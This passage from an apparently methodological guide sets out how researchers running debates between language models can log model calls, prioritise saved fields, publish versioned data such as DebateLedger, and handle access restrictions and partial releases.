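  judge_call: d0417-c07             # Which model judged, and how did it run?
  judge_prompt: judge-v2.txt        # What were the instructions?
  order_shown: opposition first     # Could reading order have mattered?
  raw_answer: "Opposition, 64"      # What did the judge write?
  parsed_winner: opposition         # How did the parser read it?
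```

In this example, the script requested a model by its alias and got a reply from a particular version, but only on the second attempt. A finished transcript would not show which version the alias pointed to or that the call was retried. The judge is also a model, so its request and reply have their own call record, which the verdict refers to by ID.

The seed in the debate layer covers only the script's random choices, such as which debater argues which side. A sampling seed, if the provider accepts one, is a separate setting and belongs with the temperature.

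An empty field is ambiguous. If the temperature is blank, the script may not have sent one, the provider may have rejected it, or the researchers may have forgotten to save it. Readers can't tell which of these explains the missing temperatures in Li and colleagues' probes. Labels such as "not sent", "rejected" and "not saved" avoid the ambiguity.

Some providers return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and some return only the number of reasoning tokens. The script should save whatever the provider returns and label any summary as such, so that nobody mistakes it for the complete reasoning.

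### What to save first

Fields that nobody can recover later should have priority over those that a program can calculate from other fields.

| Priority | Field | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw replies, including failed attempts, and human judges' answers | A new request produces new text |
| 2 | Returned model name, provider, time, stop reason, token counts | Invoices or file dates may give the time, but usually not the rest |
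| 3 | Exact requests with all settings | Rebuilding them takes the original code, inputs and software versions |
| 4 | The provider's documentation and terms on that day | A web archive may have a copy |
| 5 | Sides, seeds, reading order, reasons for exclusions | The transcript may show the sides, but rarely the reasons |
| 6 | Protocol, code version, motions | The project's version history may contain them |
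| 7 | Parsed answers, winners, ratings | A program can calculate them again |

A script can record nearly everything in the top three rows by saving the whole request, the whole reply and the time. A typical API reply contains the model name, the stop reason and the token counts along with the text, but many scripts keep only the text.

The script should save each reply to disk before parsing it, because a crash in the parser can destroy a reply the researchers have paid for. It should also save each request as the software library sends it, since the library may add default settings. The request's headers usually contain the researcher's secret API key, which the script must remove before saving the request.

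Storage space is rarely a good reason to save less. Suppose two debaters each give one speech in each of three rounds, writing simultaneously, and each speech is 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes. Each request repeats the speeches from earlier rounds, so the debaters' prompts contain 12 copies (4 in the second round and 8 in the third). Six judges who each read the whole debate add 36 copies. With the six originals, this makes 54 speeches, or 162 kilobytes. If each of the 12 requests also includes 5 kilobytes of instructions, the total is about 220 kilobytes per debate. Ten thousand such debates need about 2.2 gigabytes, and much less after compression because much of the text repeats.

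With best-of-N selection, keeping 48 candidates for each of the six speeches adds about 860 kilobytes per debate, which is still manageable.

The labour involved is a more serious objection. A single function that handles all requests can save the calls automatically, but somebody has to write the documentation, check the files and answer questions for years. If researchers skip this work, other people have to do it, and it is harder for them. Five members of Angermeir and colleagues' team built the software for their reruns, and the team still could not reproduce most of the 18 papers.

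An easy test before publication is to give the files to a colleague who didn't work on the study. The colleague recalculates the main result on another computer without access to any model, then picks a few calls at random and tries to explain exactly what each model received.

### Guidelines, metadata and log formats

Researchers can take some of this from the software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues. The group first published the guidelines in August 2025 and had revised them three times by June 2026. They also maintain an online version, so a paper that follows the guidelines should give the date of the version it used.

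Baltes and colleagues give eight guidelines, each divided into requirements and recommendations. Those most relevant to a run record cover model versions and configurations, the design of the prompts and the surrounding system, and session traces, which are logs of the interactions and the running software. They also recommend including an open model as a baseline. For each kind of information, they specify whether it belongs in the paper or may go into supplementary material. This is useful for debates, where the complete prompts would fill hundreds of pages.

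Researchers disagree about how many prompts to publish. Baltes and colleagues favour fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. They contrast this with Navarro and colleagues' guidelines for research on human-computer interaction, under which authors select prompts by how central they are to the paper's claims. Selection may be reasonable when a model does a minor task, but it works badly in a debate because each prompt affects a speech, which becomes part of the next debater's prompt.

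NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist that authors fill in and publish with their papers. They answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and justify the answer. The checklist covers code, data, experimental settings, statistics, computing resources and licences. Authors do not have to release code, and for closed models the checklist requires only "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

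The checklist describes a paper as a whole, so an answer can be reasonable even if the records of individual runs have gaps. Li and colleagues answered "yes" when asked whether they had specified all the settings, but noted in their justification that version details for closed models and some older records were incomplete. They answered "no" on computing resources, and also on open access to data and code because part of their material is restricted.

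Answers can also go out of date when a paper changes. Li and colleagues' answer about proofs refers to a lemma in one section and a proof with three numbered assumptions in an appendix. That section now has no lemma, and the appendix has only a simplified calculation that they say is not a theoretical contribution. Authors should recheck their answers after the last revision.

Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset in a form that programs can read. The description can include the files, their hashes, the licence and the fields in each record. This makes a dataset easier to find and load, but researchers still have to decide which fields to collect. Validation checks whether the description follows the format, so a dataset's metadata can pass even if some settings were never saved. Li and colleagues published validated Croissant metadata for DebateLedger,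 although some of their probes have no recorded temperature.

An evaluation tool can record much of the data for the call layer. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, logs each run's model, settings, software versions, messages, outputs, token counts, errors and scores. A debate study also needs the motion, sides, visible history and reading order, which researchers can add as metadata. They should check in a trial run that the log includes the provider's raw reply, because the name of the host behind a reseller may appear only there.

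Inspect or a similar tool can record the calls, Croissant can describe the published files, and the guidelines and checklist can help authors decide what the paper has to explain. A group with its own scripts can keep using them as long as its logs contain the same information.

### DebateLedger's release

Li and colleagues give their data a version number, 1.0.4 in the current release. If they run a commercial model again, they plan to publish the results as a new version and leave the old ones in place. The release also includes both sets of debates for the four Qwen models that they reran with reasoning off, so readers can see how much the results changed.

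For a selection of files, they publish the number of records, the time range and the start of the file's hash:

| Run | Records | Time range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, debates | 200 | 26 April 2026, 23:53:42 to 23:56:02 |
| Qwen3-32B on their own machine, debates | 200 | 27 April 2026, 09:22:56 to 11:21:36 |
| Mistral Small 4 through OpenRouter, debates | 20 | 27 April 2026, 08:59:28 to 09:04:00 |
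| Gemma 4 31B, probes | 1,800 | Incomplete |

The Gemini run took two minutes and 20 seconds, so the model is unlikely to have been updated partway through. But the printed times have no time zone. The run ended four minutes before midnight, so its date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) could be 26 or 27 April, depending on the clock's time zone. Storing every time in UTC would give readers the date they need to compare the run with a provider's list of updates.

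The table in the paper shows the first 12 characters of each hash. These are enough to detect an accidental change, since two different files would share them by chance about once in 280 trillion cases. The full 64-character hash also protects against someone deliberately constructing a matching file.

A matching hash doesn't show that a file was right to begin with. One archived run of Qwen3-32B used the wrong set of questions, so Li and colleagues had to exclude it from the later group of models. The archived file would still have matched its own hash. The script could have caught the mistake before the run by comparing the hash of the question list with the one in the protocol and stopping if they differed.

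Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, so they could repeat the run with the right questions. Majority accuracy rose from 36.5% before the discussion to 51.0% after it, with 8 collapses and 37 corrections.

Li and colleagues did not keep the individual probe records for nine Anthropic and OpenAI models, so they removed those models from the panel that tested different system messages. None of the 22 remaining models is from either company. Another table gives averages for most of the missing models (GPT-5.4, for example, changed its answer in 12.1% of probes), but without the records, readers can't check these averages or apply another parser.

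The release also includes scripts that use the stored data, without calling any model, to recalculate the counts of collapses and corrections, the correlation between model families, and the results of testing stopping rules on 6,525 debates. A separate page sorts the results by how far others can reproduce them. Some can be recalculated exactly from the public files, some are available only as totals, some depend on commercial models that may change, and some require restricted text. More papers should include such a page, because "code and data available" can mean any of these.

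To help others add models, Li and colleagues designed a summary card and filled it in for Phi-4-mini. The card gives 2,161 debates, an initial majority accuracy of 50.6%, 112 collapses and 174 corrections. Readers can check the final accuracy from these numbers alone:

50.6% + (174 − 112) / 2,161 = 53.5%

which matches the card. But the card also has the model changing its answer in 43.7% of probes, while the main table of models has 46.9%. The lower figure matches an older set of probes whose individual records no longer exist. A run ID beside each number would have told readers which set it came from.

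### Reasons to restrict access

Li and colleagues publish their code under the MIT licence and their tables under the Creative Commons CC BY 4.0 licence, but they restrict access to the full transcripts and the arguments designed to talk a model out of a correct answer. They are concerned that others could use these as a collection of misleading answers. People who request access must identify themselves, explain their research, and agree not to pass the text on or use it to train persuasion systems for real users. Li and colleagues aim to reply within ten working days and give a reason if they refuse.

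The restriction protects less than it appears to, since the paper's appendix prints examples of the misleading arguments at all four strengths, and the paper states that a determined person could write similar ones. It also prevents researchers without access from testing a new parser on the full text. For debates about exam questions, the danger seems small enough to publish the transcripts. The case for restricting access is stronger if the debaters were optimised to persuade people about elections or medical treatment, especially if the record includes the selected speeches with their persuasion scores.

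Researchers may not own everything in a transcript. For example, DebateLedger uses questions from existing benchmarks, and Khan and colleagues' debates quote science-fiction stories. If a licence doesn't allow republication, the public record can contain an ID and a hash of the passage instead of the text. Others can then get the passage from its owner and confirm that they have the same version. The release should also mention any limits that providers' terms place on the use of a model's output, such as a ban on using it to train a competing model.

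Debates between models on public questions usually involve no personal data unless people judge them. The judges' written reasons may reveal a profession, an illness or a political opinion, and in a small group a few such details can identify someone. Researchers should ask for consent to publication before the study, replace names with codes, and store the list linking codes to names separately. They may still have to publish the verdicts without the reasons.

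None of these objections justifies leaving the data unsaved, except where the law or the judges' consent requires deletion. Researchers can restrict access to the files and make them public later.

### What a partial release can support

How much others can do with a partial release depends on which part is missing:

| Public part | What others can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Result of each debate, without text | Recount wins, compare motions, calculate new confidence intervals | Check the parser or read the arguments |
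| Results and the judge's raw answers | Also check how the parser read the verdicts | Have another judge assess the debates |
| Transcripts without the requests | Use a new judge, study the arguments | Rule out a difference in the prompts |
| Everything except hidden reasoning | Nearly all re-analysis, and reruns while the models last | Study how a model planned its speech |

DebateLedger's public files include a table with one row for each of the main debates, giving the outcome and how far the copies agreed in each round. Readers can use it to recalculate how well the first round predicts a collapse, and to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single debates. Because the table has no text from the debates, readers can't use it to find out whether the copies gave way to good arguments or bad ones.

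Researchers who can't release the transcripts can publish a small sample, checked for private and copyrighted material, so that outsiders can write programs that can read the transcript format. The researchers can then run those programs on the full set and return only the totals. If they also publish hashes of the restricted files, anyone who gets access years later can confirm that the files are the ones used in the original study.
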